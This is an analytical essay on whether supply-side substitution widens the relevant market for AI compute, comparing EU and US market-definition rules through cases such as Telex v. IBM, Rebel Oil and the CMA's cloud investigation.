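# Supply-side substitution in AI compute: whether switchable capacity widens the market and restrains the leading developers

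## What a relevant market is, and how computing capacity for AI is produced

In competition law, supply-side substitution concerns producers that do not sell a given product but could soon start, using their existing plant and at little extra cost. Competition authorities sometimes treat such producers as part of the market for that product, much as if they already sold it. The more of these producers an authority includes, the larger the market appears and the smaller each established seller's share appears.

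Developers of the strongest AI models, usually called frontier models, need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute. Only a few firms design the chips, and fewer still can manufacture them. Yet much other capacity looks adaptable, including factories that make phone processors, production lines for ordinary computer memory, and data centres that run finished models and might train new ones. Whether that capacity widens the market, and whether it restrains the leading developers, depends partly on what lawyers and economists mean by a market and partly on how compute is produced.

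### Markets and market power

In competition law, a relevant market is the set of products, and the area, within which firms effectively constrain one another. It is usually narrower than what businesses call a market, which can mean an industry or a region where a company sells. An authority such as the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, defines the relevant market when it needs to know how strong a firm is, for instance because two rivals plan to merge or a large company may have abused its position. Officials can then list the firm's competitors and add up everyone's sales. Defining the market is an intermediate step, because under the *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), officials decide whether there is a problem only after a wider assessment, which also considers weaker constraints from outside the market.

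The purpose of defining a market is to find market power. A firm has market power if it can profitably keep prices above the competitive level for some time, or keep output, quality, variety or innovation below that level. Quality and innovation matter in assessing AI developers because many people use AI models without paying and developers compete heavily on what their models can do. Size alone does not give a firm market power, since even a very large seller has little of it if its customers would leave after a modest price rise. A small seller may have a lot if its product has no close substitutes.

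### What restrains a seller

The European Commission used paper as an example in an earlier version of its guidance, the *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (1997). Suppose the mills that make high-quality paper for art books raise their prices. Publishers cannot switch to ordinary writing paper, because an art book printed on it would look terrible. If they have no other suitable paper to buy, demand substitution (customers switching to another product) does little to restrain the mills.

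But other mills make writing paper on machines that can also make art paper. Their owners can switch production quickly and at negligible cost, and a higher price for art paper gives them a reason to do it. This switching is called supply-side substitution. It protects even publishers who have never heard of these mills, because the art-paper makers know that a price rise would bring new paper onto the market within weeks. The Commission concluded in 1997 that it would put the grades in one market and add up their sales, rather than define a separate market for each.

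A cardboard maker would have to install new machinery, hire people who know the trade and win over publishers before it could sell any art paper. It may still put pressure on the existing mills, but that pressure is less immediate and depends on the company deciding to invest and then succeeding. Economists call this potential competition. The Commission leaves it out when defining the market and considers it afterwards, asking how likely entry is, how soon it would come and on what scale.

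The EU's General Court has said that supply-side substitution and potential competition overlap in part and differ mainly in immediacy, a remark the European Commission cites in its current notice. The distinction can greatly affect market shares. If the writing-paper mills count as substitutes, their sales go into the market total and every art-paper mill's share shrinks. If they are only potential competitors, the shares stay the same and the mills enter the analysis later, as a possible reason to worry less about high shares. The legal conditions for counting them as substitutes are stricter than the paper example might suggest.

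A producer with suitable machinery may still be unable to switch products quickly and cheaply. A bottling plant can in principle fill its bottles with almost any drink, yet the European Commission declined to treat branded beverages as one market on that ground. Before a bottler can sell a new drink, it has to test it, advertise it and get it into shops. These steps cost money and take time, and they are harder than switching the machinery. AI compute resembles the paper mill in some ways and the bottling plant in others, and much of the disagreement about how wide the market is is about which comparison fits.

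### The hypothetical monopolist test

To decide where a market ends, analysts often start with a narrow group of products and imagine that a single firm sells all of them. They ask whether this hypothetical monopolist would make more money by raising the price slightly, usually by 5 to 10 percent, and keeping it there. If so, the group is a market, because nothing outside it restrains its sellers enough to be included. If too many customers would leave, the analysts add the product those customers would switch to and repeat the test.

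The 1997 notice applies the test to flavours of soft drink. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bottle of flavour A sells for €1.00 and costs €0.60 to make, and the seller moves 1,000 bottles a day, for a daily profit of €400. A 5 percent price rise lifts the profit on each bottle from 40 to 45 cents. The rise is profitable if the seller keeps at least 889 of its 1,000 sales. If sales drop to 850, profit falls to €382.50, so the rise is unprofitable and flavour A is not a market by itself.

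Next the analyst gives the imaginary firm flavour B as well. Suppose 90 of the 150 lost sales go to flavour B, where each bottle also earns 40 cents. The firm gets €36 back and ends with €418.50, more than the €400 it started with. The same price rise is now profitable, so flavours A and B together can form a market. Customers behave identically in both calculations, but the imaginary firm now owns more of their alternatives.

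The test can define a market too broadly when a firm already charges a monopoly price, because customers may then be close to switching to poor substitutes, and the test will include those substitutes in the market. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after an American case about the wrapping material. The test is also hard to run where firms compete on quality or innovation, or give the product away. The European Commission accepts both points, and in most cases it uses the test as a way of thinking about the evidence, without doing a calculation. The test probably can't do more than that for AI models, at least for those that people use for free.

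So far, the experiment has covered only customers. Producers who can switch production are usually a further consideration, because they too can make a price rise unprofitable by offering new supply to the customers who stayed. To judge whether they would, an analyst needs to know what each producer in the chain does.

### From a chip design to a running model

AI models run mostly on accelerators, chips built to do many calculations in parallel. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, describes the supply chain from the design of such a chip to a developer renting time on it. Design alone takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars.

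Nvidia is the leading designer of AI accelerators, and AMD is its closest rival in GPUs. Neither owns a chip factory. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, chiefly for their own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) ranks Google's chip, the TPU, as the most mature of these efforts. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium chip, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In China, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu have their own accelerators.

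A design also needs software before anyone can use it well. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the published version of the same background note, explains that Nvidia built a programming environment called CUDA around its GPUs, and that CUDA has in effect become the industry standard. A rival chip with equally fast hardware therefore still needs suitable software before customers will move to it.

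The designer sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For accelerators, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The alternatives are Samsung and Intel. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that Samsung has lately won some business, including chips for Tesla that TSMC will also make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. All foundries that make the newest chips depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

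The foundry produces wafers of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. These dies need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so the accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. One of Google's recent TPUs has 192 gigabytes of HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. TSMC may eventually become a fourth large producer of advanced memory. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that TSMC has started drawing up plans for one type, 3D DRAM, at Nvidia's request.

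Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the memory into a single working part. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), but other companies take part. In a November 2026 press release, Nvidia named Amkor and Siliconware Precision Industries as packaging partners, and Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as suppliers of substrates, the base layers on which the package sits. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory bought before packaging starts.

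An accelerator is assembled from parts made in different factories, so a shortage of any one part limits how many accelerators can be produced. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the three main bottlenecks, and all three have been in tight supply since 2023. A foundry that switched a production line from phone chips to accelerator dies would not increase the supply of accelerators unless memory and packaging were also available for the extra dies.

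Some capacity is also committed to one customer for years ahead, so a plant may be technically able to serve someone else but not free to do so. Nvidia has been reserving capacity through 2028 at nearly every stage of its supply chain, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). In one of several such deals, Kinsus plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level, with the addition due in the third quarter of 2028.

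Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the accelerators into servers and assemble the servers into racks. Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in one rack. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the system had shipped. Data-centre operators install the racks, supply them with electricity and cooling, and connect them through fast networks so that thousands of accelerators can work on the same job. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta run the largest fleets. The first three rent out much of theirs as cloud services, as do Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave, while Meta has built mainly for its own use. Economists use the term "captive" for capacity that a firm uses and does not sell, and whether to count it is a recurring problem in measuring markets.

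Developers are at the end of the chain. To train a model, they first have it learn from a vast body of text and other data (pretraining), then refine it in further stages, often by having it practise tasks and rewarding good results. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both use accelerators, often the same ones, but a large training run connects a great many of them for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of separate requests that a company can spread over many machines and sites. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in frontier training.

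Google develops AI models, but it also designs chips, runs data centres and sells cloud services, so it can be a supplier, customer and competitor to the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud firms, some of which offer their own models. It makes little sense to speak of one "AI compute market", because accelerators, rented computing time and finished models are different products with different buyers, and each may be a separate market.

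### Width, speed and restraint

People who cite adaptable capacity as a reason not to worry about the leading developers are usually making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the market is wide because many producers could switch into it. The second is that a rival could therefore train a frontier model fairly soon. The third is that the leaders know this and already behave as if they faced that rival.

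If a dozen cloud companies could all move their accelerators from inference to training within a week, at almost no cost, the market for training capacity would be wide and no single cloud company could raise the rent much. This would help a newcomer that wanted to train a frontier model, but the newcomer would still need researchers, data, a training method that works at that scale, and weeks or months to run the training. A paper mill that changes grades can immediately make the product its customers want, whereas a data centre that changes over to training has only started work on the product. The width of the market for compute is therefore a fairly poor guide to how long a rival would take to produce a competing model.

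Even a short delay would not determine how the leaders behave. Fear of a rival will lead a leading developer to hold down its prices or keep improving its models only if it expects that rival to take customers it would otherwise keep. It might not expect this, because the newcomer could spend six months matching today's best model and find that the leaders had improved theirs by then. The newcomer could also depend for its compute on a cloud company that sells its own models, or find that investors will not fund a contest it may well lose.

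A narrow market definition does not show that the leading developers are unrestrained. The Commission's approach leaves potential competitors out of the market and then assesses their effect on the incumbents, which can be large. An analyst might conclude that hardly any capacity can switch fast enough to count and that each leading developer has a large share of a small market, but that the leaders still fear a well-funded company eighteen months behind them.

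## When producers able to switch count as part of the market

European and American competition officials differ on when in their analysis they count a producer able to switch. The European Commission sometimes widens the market to include both the product a firm makes now and the one it could switch to, along with everyone who makes either. The US agencies define the market by what customers would buy, then count individual outside firms that could switch as sellers in it. The two methods can produce quite different market shares from the same facts, and American courts have not always followed the agencies.

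### The European conditions

The European Commission defines markets mainly by how customers switch between products. In its experience, switching by producers matters only in specific cases, typically when firms make several related products with the same assets and processes, as the paper mills do. The Commission puts such products in one market only if switching by producers restrains sellers as effectively and immediately as switching by customers would, and if competitive conditions are similar across the range.

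The Commission counts producers able to switch as part of the market only if four conditions all hold. First, most, if not all, suppliers can switch production between the products. Second, they incur only insignificant additional risks or sunk costs (money a firm cannot recover if it later leaves the market) when they switch. Third, they have an incentive to switch when relative prices or demand change, and would do so. Fourth, they can offer all the products effectively in the short term.

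Although one large producer could restrain a seller on its own, most suppliers must be able to switch because widening the market adds the sales of all of them. If an authority puts writing paper in the same market as art paper, it counts the sales of every writing-paper mill, including those whose machines could never make art paper. The error is small when nearly all the mills can switch, but when only one in ten can, most of the added sales belong to firms that put no pressure on the art-paper makers.

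The condition on cost covers risk as well as money. A producer might spend almost nothing on conversion and still endanger its relationship with an existing customer by taking capacity away. Producers also need an incentive to switch, and a firm that earns more from its present product has no reason to leave it, however easily it could. The Commission therefore looks at whether producers have switched in the past, as well as at the barriers and costs they would face.

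The Commission defines the short term by comparing producers with customers, not by setting a number of months. A producer must be able to market the product in a time not significantly longer than customers would need to move to another substitute. If the buyers of a chip could move to a rival design within a month, a factory that needs a year to start making such chips is too slow. If the buyers would need eight months to rewrite and test their software, a factory that needs nine might be fast enough.

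Stainless steel met the conditions when the Commission reviewed the merger of the steelmakers Outokumpu and Inoxum. The Commission found that customers could not use different grades for the same purpose, but manufacturers could switch between grades in the short term, on the same equipment and at limited extra cost. Manufacturers also had no particular difficulty with distribution, so they could compete for orders of any grade. The Commission therefore put the various grades in one market.

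The outcome was different for tinplate, the tin-coated steel used to make food cans. When Tata Steel and ThyssenKrupp proposed a joint venture, the Commission had to decide whether tinplate belonged in the same market as a similar steel coated with chromium. Some production lines, known as swing lines, could make both, but only one competing supplier had such lines, and switching on them played no material role in the market. The Commission placed the two products in separate markets. It considered that supplier's ability to switch when it later assessed the effects of the deal.

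In a case involving the dairy companies Lactalis and Nuova Castelli, the Commission's investigation indicated that mozzarella producers could not start making ricotta quickly or without significant cost, and that ricotta producers faced similar obstacles to making and selling mascarpone. The Commission may place products in separate markets for such reasons even when some firms already make several of them, because owning both a mozzarella plant and a ricotta plant does not show that a firm can convert one into the other.

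The Commission also declines to widen a market if switching would require a firm to adjust its assets significantly outside the regular course of business or to make lasting strategic decisions. The second condition could matter a good deal for AI. A cloud company that moves accelerators from one tenant to another is doing its ordinary business. If it stops renting them out so that it can train its own frontier model, it has arguably made a strategic decision, even if the technical change is the same.

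The Commission treats products built to order somewhat differently. A railway cannot use a train built to another railway's specifications, so on the demand side each order might be its own market. The Commission can still put the orders in one market if the same suppliers can, and generally do, make offers that meet different customers' specifications. It applies this reasoning to trains, gas turbines and construction projects. A large data centre that a cloud company builds to one developer's requirements looks rather similar, and the evidence to collect would be which companies bid for such contracts.

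### The American rule

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the work of reviewing mergers. Under their December 2023 *Merger Guidelines*, they define markets by demand alone. A factory's ability to make a second product does not bring that product into the market. Officials consider the factory's owner at the next step, when they list the market's participants.

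The list includes current sellers, firms committed to entering in the near future, and what the agencies call rapid entrants. A rapid entrant does not supply the market now but very likely would enter it quickly, with direct competitive impact and without significant sunk costs, in response to a small but significant change in competitive conditions. An American official looking at the paper mills would define a market for art paper alone, then count each writing-paper mill that met this description as a participant, with a share based on the art paper it could be expected to supply.

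The agencies apply the definition to each firm separately, whether or not most producers could switch. The one tinplate rival with swing lines could therefore have qualified as a rapid entrant, although one such firm was not enough for the Commission to widen the European market. Technical ability to switch would not have been sufficient, because the definition requires a response that is "very likely" and has "direct competitive impact".

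Where goods are fairly uniform and a supplier's success depends mainly on its costs and capacity, a firm may qualify because it has efficient idle plant or swing capacity, meaning capacity now serving an adjacent market that it could easily and profitably move. But idle plant may be idle because it is inefficient, and capacity in an adjacent market may not be available, so under the agencies' guidelines having either is not enough by itself. It should count for even less where reputation and experience matter to customers, as they do when choosing a company to host an expensive training run that may fail.

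Slower or costlier entry is considered at a later stage, when the merging companies can argue that newcomers would replace the competition their deal removes. The agencies ask whether entry would be timely, likely and sufficient. Roughly, entrants must arrive before customers suffer, have good reason to expect a profit, and be able to compete about as strongly as one of the merging firms did. A company planning to enter in two years will often fail these tests.

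The same stage covers repositioning, in which an existing firm changes its products or moves its capacity. In a footnote, the agencies add that repositioning to relieve a loss of competition in one market may reduce competition in the market the firm came from. Suppose a cloud company moved a third of its accelerators from inference to training. Training customers would gain a supplier, but inference customers would have less capacity available and might pay more. Anyone who counts those accelerators as a restraint on training prices should therefore subtract at least some of them from inference capacity.

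The guidelines describe how the agencies intend to enforce the law, but they do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They still affect many deals that no judge will see. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) describes early concerns about deals that officials would investigate more extensively and deals that companies might never attempt. The guidelines also cover only mergers, so a company that sues a rival for monopolization has to rely on earlier court decisions.

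The leaders of both agencies confirmed the guidelines on February 18, 2025, when Ferguson, the FTC's chair, told staff that they were in effect and would be the framework for reviewing mergers. Many people had expected the second Trump administration to revoke or substantially rewrite them, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). No replacement appears to have followed. The EU's 2024 notice also appears to remain in place. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September that EU officials planned to complete a reform by the end of 2026, but that reform concerns the separate guidelines for assessing mergers.

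### Cans, petrol pumps and sugar

In *Continental Can* (1973), the EU's Court of Justice considered an American packaging company that had taken control of a large German can maker and then bought a Dutch one. The Commission had found the company dominant in three German markets: cans for meat, cans for fish, and metal lids for glass jars. The Court annulled the decision. It held that the Commission had to show not only that customers used a can for a particular food, but also that makers of other metal containers, such as those for fruit and vegetables, could not make a simple adaptation and enter the market with enough strength to be a serious counterweight.

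The Court thus considered how easily firms could adapt and how strong those firms were. It also put the burden of proof on the authority, which had to rule out switching before it could rely on a narrow market. By contrast, the Commission's 2024 notice sets out conditions that must hold before it will widen a market. A notice cannot overrule the Court, however, so a company accused of dominance in a narrow part of the AI supply chain would probably cite *Continental Can* early in its defence.

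In *Rebel Oil* (1995), two petrol retailers in Las Vegas accused the oil company ARCO of selling below cost to drive out its rivals. They proposed a market limited to self-service petrol sold for cash, in which ARCO was strong. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected this market because full-service stations could convert their pumps to cash-only self-service at virtually no cost. If ARCO raised its prices later, those stations would take its customers. The court held that defining a market by demand alone is a mistake, and it widened this one to all retail petrol in the city.

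ARCO had about 44 percent of the wider market. The judges thought this share could support a claim of attempted monopolization if entry barriers were high and rivals could not expand their output, so they let that claim continue. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia have their headquarters. A private antitrust suit over AI compute might come before judges who have to follow *Rebel Oil* and consider supply when defining the market, whatever the federal agencies do in their own merger reviews.

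In *U.S. Sugar* (2023), the Department of Justice tried to stop a large sugar producer from buying Imperial Sugar, which had a refinery in Georgia. The government proposed a market that covered sales by refiners but left out distributors, who buy refined sugar and resell it. It argued that distributors depend on refiners for supply and so cannot discipline them. The trial judge found that distributors compete with refiners for customers and help hold prices down, and the Third Circuit appeals court accepted this. The same question could arise over companies that rent accelerators from a cloud provider and resell the time. Whether they restrain that provider depends on whether they can get capacity from another supplier.

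The government also failed to establish a regional market in the south-eastern United States, because sugar moves readily across the country from places with a surplus to places with a shortage. Producers elsewhere could supply the region by shipping to different customers, without converting any factories. Under the agencies' method, an official could have kept the region as the market and counted those producers as participants. The courts instead treated the movement of sugar as a reason to reject the regional market, and the government lost its case.

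### Telex against IBM

The closest precedent for compute is *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975), in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, widened a market for computer equipment because manufacturers could adapt their products cheaply. A computer of the time consisted of a central processing unit and peripherals, such as tape drives, disk drives, printers and additional memory. The peripherals made up between half and three quarters of a system's price. Telex made copies of IBM's peripherals that plugged into IBM processors and usually cost less than the originals. Two or three firms made such copies in 1966, and about a hundred did by the trial in 1973.

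IBM answered with price cuts and discounted long leases. For example, it rented one new disk unit for $1,550 a month when equivalent older equipment cost $2,875. Telex sued for monopolization, and the trial judge, Sherman Christensen, accepted that peripherals compatible with IBM processors formed a separate market. In that market, IBM had 90 percent of 1970 tape unit revenue and 99.6 percent of memory revenue. The judge awarded Telex $259.5 million, then one of the largest antitrust awards in American history.

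IBM argued that the market should include peripherals made for other companies' computers. With those included, IBM calculated that it had 45.6 percent of tape equipment and 30.3 percent of disks and memory. American courts have generally inferred a monopoly only when a company has more than half of a market. After the trial, Christensen told IBM, in effect, that if he was wrong about the market, the company had been entitled to act as it did.

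A tape drive built for a Honeywell computer would not work with an IBM processor unless its manufacturer changed the interface through which the two communicate. Customers could not substitute one drive for the other, but the manufacturer might be able to adapt its drive, and much of the appeal was about how difficult that was.

IBM claimed that modifying an interface cost less than 1 percent of a product's purchase price. IBM had a great deal at stake, but other evidence also suggested that the cost was low. Christensen himself had found that an interface cost about the same to develop for any system and was not a substantial part of the cost of developing a device. Norgaard (1976), in *Monopolization of Computer Peripheral Equipment*, cites the trial court's finding that Telex spent $42,000 on the engineering needed to make its first tape drive work with IBM's System 360.

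Some of the most damaging evidence came from Telex. Mr. Grant, a senior vice president, first testified that he was not qualified to discuss interfaces. He then agreed that he had described the engineering expense as minimal and had been urging colleagues for about two years to adapt Telex's products to other companies' computers. When RCA left the computer business, Telex began selling one of its IBM-compatible tape units for use with RCA processors. In February 1972, Telex's chairman planned a letter to computer manufacturers offering to adapt its equipment to their machines for free.

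The appeal judges concluded that manufacturers could interchange the products "with minimal financial outlay". They held that the market had to include all peripherals, whichever computer they plugged into, and called the narrower definition plain error. They also held that IBM's price cuts and leases were ordinary competitive behaviour and would have been lawful even if IBM had monopoly power. Because Telex would have lost the antitrust case on either ground, the decision is a less clear test of supply-side substitution than people sometimes assume.

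Nearly all of this evidence was about cost. Christensen had found only that suppliers could switch "in various instances", if the rewards were attractive and computer makers did not use defensive tactics against them. He thought the possibility was not immediate enough to widen the market. The appeal judges quoted his finding but gave these qualifications little weight.

Norgaard, a Denver lawyer, thought the Tenth Circuit had got the law wrong. Under the leading Supreme Court decision, on cellophane, the test is whether buyers can readily switch to another product. The lower-court cases the Tenth Circuit relied on, about food acids, copier paper and motor oil, also involved products that buyers could already use for the same purpose. IBM had cited other cases for its supply argument, but these were about mergers with potential competitors. The courts in those cases cared about firms waiting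 at the edge of a market but did not count them as part of it.

Norgaard also objected that, in practice, a drive that could be adapted but hasn't been doesn't help a customer choosing a disk drive. Its manufacturer may lack the sales staff or factory space to serve new customers, may earn just as much from its present ones, or may prefer to avoid a fight with IBM. The court treated the Telex chairman's letter as evidence that switching was practicable, but did not mention whether any computer maker had accepted such an offer. Norgaard's impression was that computer makers generally had not.

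The point about precedent is strong, and the American agencies now define markets the way Norgaard wanted. The practical objection seems to me too broad, because customers can benefit from a drive before anyone has adapted it if IBM keeps its prices down for fear that someone will.

But that fear is reasonable only if rivals want to switch and can do so soon, and the court had little evidence on either point.

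The time it took to copy IBM's devices suggests that developing a device was harder than connecting it to an IBM system. According to Norgaard, Telex generally needed a year and a half to two years to copy a new IBM device by legal means. IBM announced its 3330 disk drive in June 1970, and makers of compatible copies did not start shipping until October 1972. At the end of that year, they had 0.7 percent of the disk drives of that generation on IBM systems. A computer maker that already had a comparable drive could perhaps have adapted it quickly. A company without one faced years of development, so the cost of connecting the finished drive to an IBM system hardly mattered.

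Norgaard did not defend the verdict against IBM, and thought that courts generally relied too heavily on market shares. Demand could also widen the market, because a customer buying a new computer compares whole systems, and good peripherals from Honeywell might persuade that customer not to choose IBM. Existing IBM customers were harder to win over because they would have to rewrite programs and retrain staff. People in the industry told Norgaard that a salesman had at best a 20 to 25 percent chance of converting such a customer, even with a better offer. Judged by demand, the market would therefore be much wider for new buyers than for existing IBM customers.

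The Supreme Court never reviewed the Tenth Circuit's reasoning because the parties settled before it decided whether to hear the case. The facts would probably give a mixed result under today's European conditions. More than 250 companies made peripherals for other systems, about 100 of them already supplied IBM users as well, and adaptation was cheap, which is fairly good evidence for a wide market in older devices. But the delay alone would probably have kept the market narrow for IBM's newest devices.

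### Market definition or market shares

Economists who prefer the American order of analysis argue that a price rise hurts customers who need a particular product, so the market should contain the products those customers could turn to. They consider producers' switching separately because it varies from firm to firm. A mill that makes 1,000 tonnes of writing paper, for example, might find it profitable to move only 100 tonnes to art paper. Widening the market would count all 1,000 tonnes, whereas treating the mill as a rapid entrant would allow an official to count about 100.

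The case for widening the market is strongest when almost every producer can switch. A steelmaker that sold none of a certain grade this year may still be able to fill an order for it next month, so its share of all stainless steel is a better guide to its strength than its zero share of that grade. Defining a separate market for each grade would also require dozens of nearly identical analyses. The American method depends on a forecast of how much capacity each outsider would move, and companies defending a merger have a strong incentive to make that forecast high.

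Another, more tactical argument is that a court may give outside producers less attention once it has seen high shares in a narrow market. In *Telex*, the trial judge inferred monopoly power from IBM's shares of the narrow market, even though he acknowledged that other manufacturers constrained IBM to some degree. Supporters of the American method can reply that this is a reason to treat shares with more care. *Rebel Oil* gives them some support, since the judges there considered entry barriers and rivals' ability to expand after they had defined the market.

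The choice of method matters most when some firms can switch some of their capacity, and should make little difference if every producer can switch all of its capacity freely. AI compute looks like a case of partial switching, because companies have different equipment, contracts and plans for using their own capacity. Counting firm by firm keeps more of this information, so it is the better method when the analyst is free to choose. In an EU case, the analyst would have to apply the four conditions and then consider any firm that failed them as a constraint from outside the market.

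Under either method, the analyst should count a producer's ability to switch only once. If counting a cloud company's spare accelerators has already reduced the leaders' shares, the same accelerators are not a separate reason to disregard those shares. The Commission can leave the market definition open if its conclusion would be the same under every plausible definition.

### Five questions to ask about any producer

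The rules and cases come down to five questions, which apply equally to a chip factory, a memory plant or a cloud fleet.

1. Who can switch? The analyst should name the firms and the plants. The European conditions require most suppliers to be able to switch, while under the American rule a single firm can count.
2. At what cost? The figure should cover everything needed to make a sale, including testing, software, staff and the risk of losing present customers. In *Telex*, the cheap interface was only one part of the work.
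3. How fast? The time runs until customers can use the product, and the European comparison is with how long they would need to move to another substitute. Preparations help to show that a firm is ready. In a 2020 case on generic medicines, the Court of Justice treated applications for marketing approval and signed supply contracts as relevant evidence of this kind.
4. With what incentive? A firm will switch if it expects to earn more than it does now, after allowing for how the established sellers might respond. Past switching after a change in prices is better evidence than a statement that switching is possible.
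5. Is the capacity free? The owner may have committed it to a customer or need it for its own use. Where the owner can move it, the analyst should also ask who loses it.

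## Choosing the product, the supply level and the area to start from

An analyst has to name a starting product, its buyers and the area in which they buy before asking who could switch into the market. The starting product is usually whatever the firm under investigation sells, or whatever both merging companies sell. This choice is harder for AI compute than for paper or petrol because one accelerator is involved in a series of sales, from the foundry's charge for manufacturing it to the developer's charge for a model. The candidate market, and the producers who might switch into it, depend on which of these prices the analyst is worried about.

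### What is sold at each level

| Level | What the seller provides | Usual buyers | What a new seller adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry services | Manufacturing of another firm's chip design | Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | More logic dies |
| Accelerators | Finished chips or complete systems | Cloud companies and developers with their own data centres | More chips to install |
| Cloud rental | Time on installed accelerators | AI developers and other businesses | More computing time |
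| Trained models | Access to a model, or a licence to run it | Businesses and the public | A competing model |

Suppose a foundry moves a production line from phone processors to accelerator dies. Chip designers gain another manufacturer for their accelerators, but customers who buy access to a model have the same sellers as before. The extra dies might eventually make compute cheaper and help someone train a competing model, though several other companies would have to act first.

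A cloud company that starts training its own model is integrating forward, which means starting to sell a product for which it previously supplied an input. The company enters the market for models but may reduce supply in the rental market, because it now uses accelerators that it could have rented to others.

A company that appears to compete with another at a different supply level may actually be its supplier. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) faced this problem when it investigated cloud services. Cloud companies sell infrastructure (raw computing, storage and networking) and ready-made platforms for building applications, and they generally argued that the two compete. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation competitive landscape working paper* (2024) applied the hypothetical monopolist test to this argument. Independent platform sellers rent the infrastructure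 their platforms run on. If a monopolist raised the price of infrastructure, these sellers would pay more and would probably pass the increase on, so customers who switched to their platforms would still pay for the infrastructure indirectly.

The same argument applies to accelerators. If one firm sold all data-centre GPUs and raised its price by 10 percent, a developer could rent GPUs instead of buying them. But the monopolist would still have sold the chips, and if GPUs made up half the cloud company's cost of providing them, that cost would have risen by 5 percent. Renting restrains the monopolist only if the cloud company has accelerators from another source, such as the TPUs that Google designs for itself.

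### Ordinary servers and accelerators

The CMA also had to decide whether renting accelerators belongs in the same market as renting ordinary servers, which run on general-purpose chips called central processing units (CPUs). Its *Cloud infrastructure services provisional decision report* (2025) gives its fullest reasoning. One developer told officials that it had moved from CPUs to GPUs, for both training and inference, as its models became more complex. Because accelerators cost much more and are harder to deploy, customers of ordinary servers were unwilling or unable to switch to them.

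One cloud company said that CPUs could handle AI training and inference, but its example was inference with a fairly small model. It also said that most of its AI customers used GPUs, and its internal documents on AI infrastructure generally discussed investment only in accelerators. The CMA was probably right to give more weight to the company's spending than to its argument.

The CMA also cited an estimate that building an AI model on accelerators behind the state of the art would cost at least 33 times as much as building it on the best ones. That compares old accelerators with new ones, so it is weak evidence about CPUs. It is more relevant to whether a frontier developer could make do with an ageing fleet. One of the works the CMA cited for the figure dates from 2020, and the exact ratio is of little use now, but a much smaller ratio would still keep old accelerators out of the market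 for frontier training.

The CMA observed that accelerators had stayed scarce while ordinary computing had spare capacity. The shortage gave producers a strong incentive to switch from ordinary computing to accelerators if they could do so easily, but they did not switch. How producers acted under a real incentive is better evidence than a company's opinion about what it could do.

However, officials asked how easily manufacturers could switch production, although the market they were defining was for cloud rental. The shortage is mostly evidence that accelerator makers could not expand quickly. A cloud company, by contrast, cannot turn a CPU server into an accelerator, so it has to buy accelerators or develop its own, and the CMA found that either option required significant investment. Here the answer is the same for manufacturers and cloud companies, but in other cases it could differ.

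The CMA was more willing to group computing, storage and networking, even though customers cannot use one in place of another. It thought supply-side substitution was likely because all the infrastructure providers already sold all three and competitive conditions seemed similar. The European Commission took a stricter approach to mozzarella and ricotta. This difference mattered little, because the CMA also thought the practices it was investigating affected all three services in much the same way, which was reason enough to study them together.

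The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025) finds that accelerated computing is still not substitutable with ordinary cloud infrastructure and that its customers are a small group, mainly AI developers. The decision puts Microsoft's and Amazon's shares of the infrastructure market in 2024 at 30 to 40 percent each. That market excludes rented accelerators, so these figures are not shares of AI compute.

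The CMA needed to decide only whether rented accelerators belonged in the same market as ordinary servers, so it did not settle the boundaries of a market for the accelerators themselves. Its decision is no authority on whether TPUs compete with GPUs or whether training and inference are separate markets.

The GW Competition & Innovation Lab at George Washington University objects in *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* that leaving accelerated computing out of the analysis overlooks a critical shift, because AI has prompted massive investment. That investment is relevant to whether Microsoft and Amazon will keep their positions, but it does not make an accelerator a substitute for a CPU, which widening the market would require. The CMA studied AI separately as an influence on cloud competition, and accepted that the relationship between the two kinds of computing might change.

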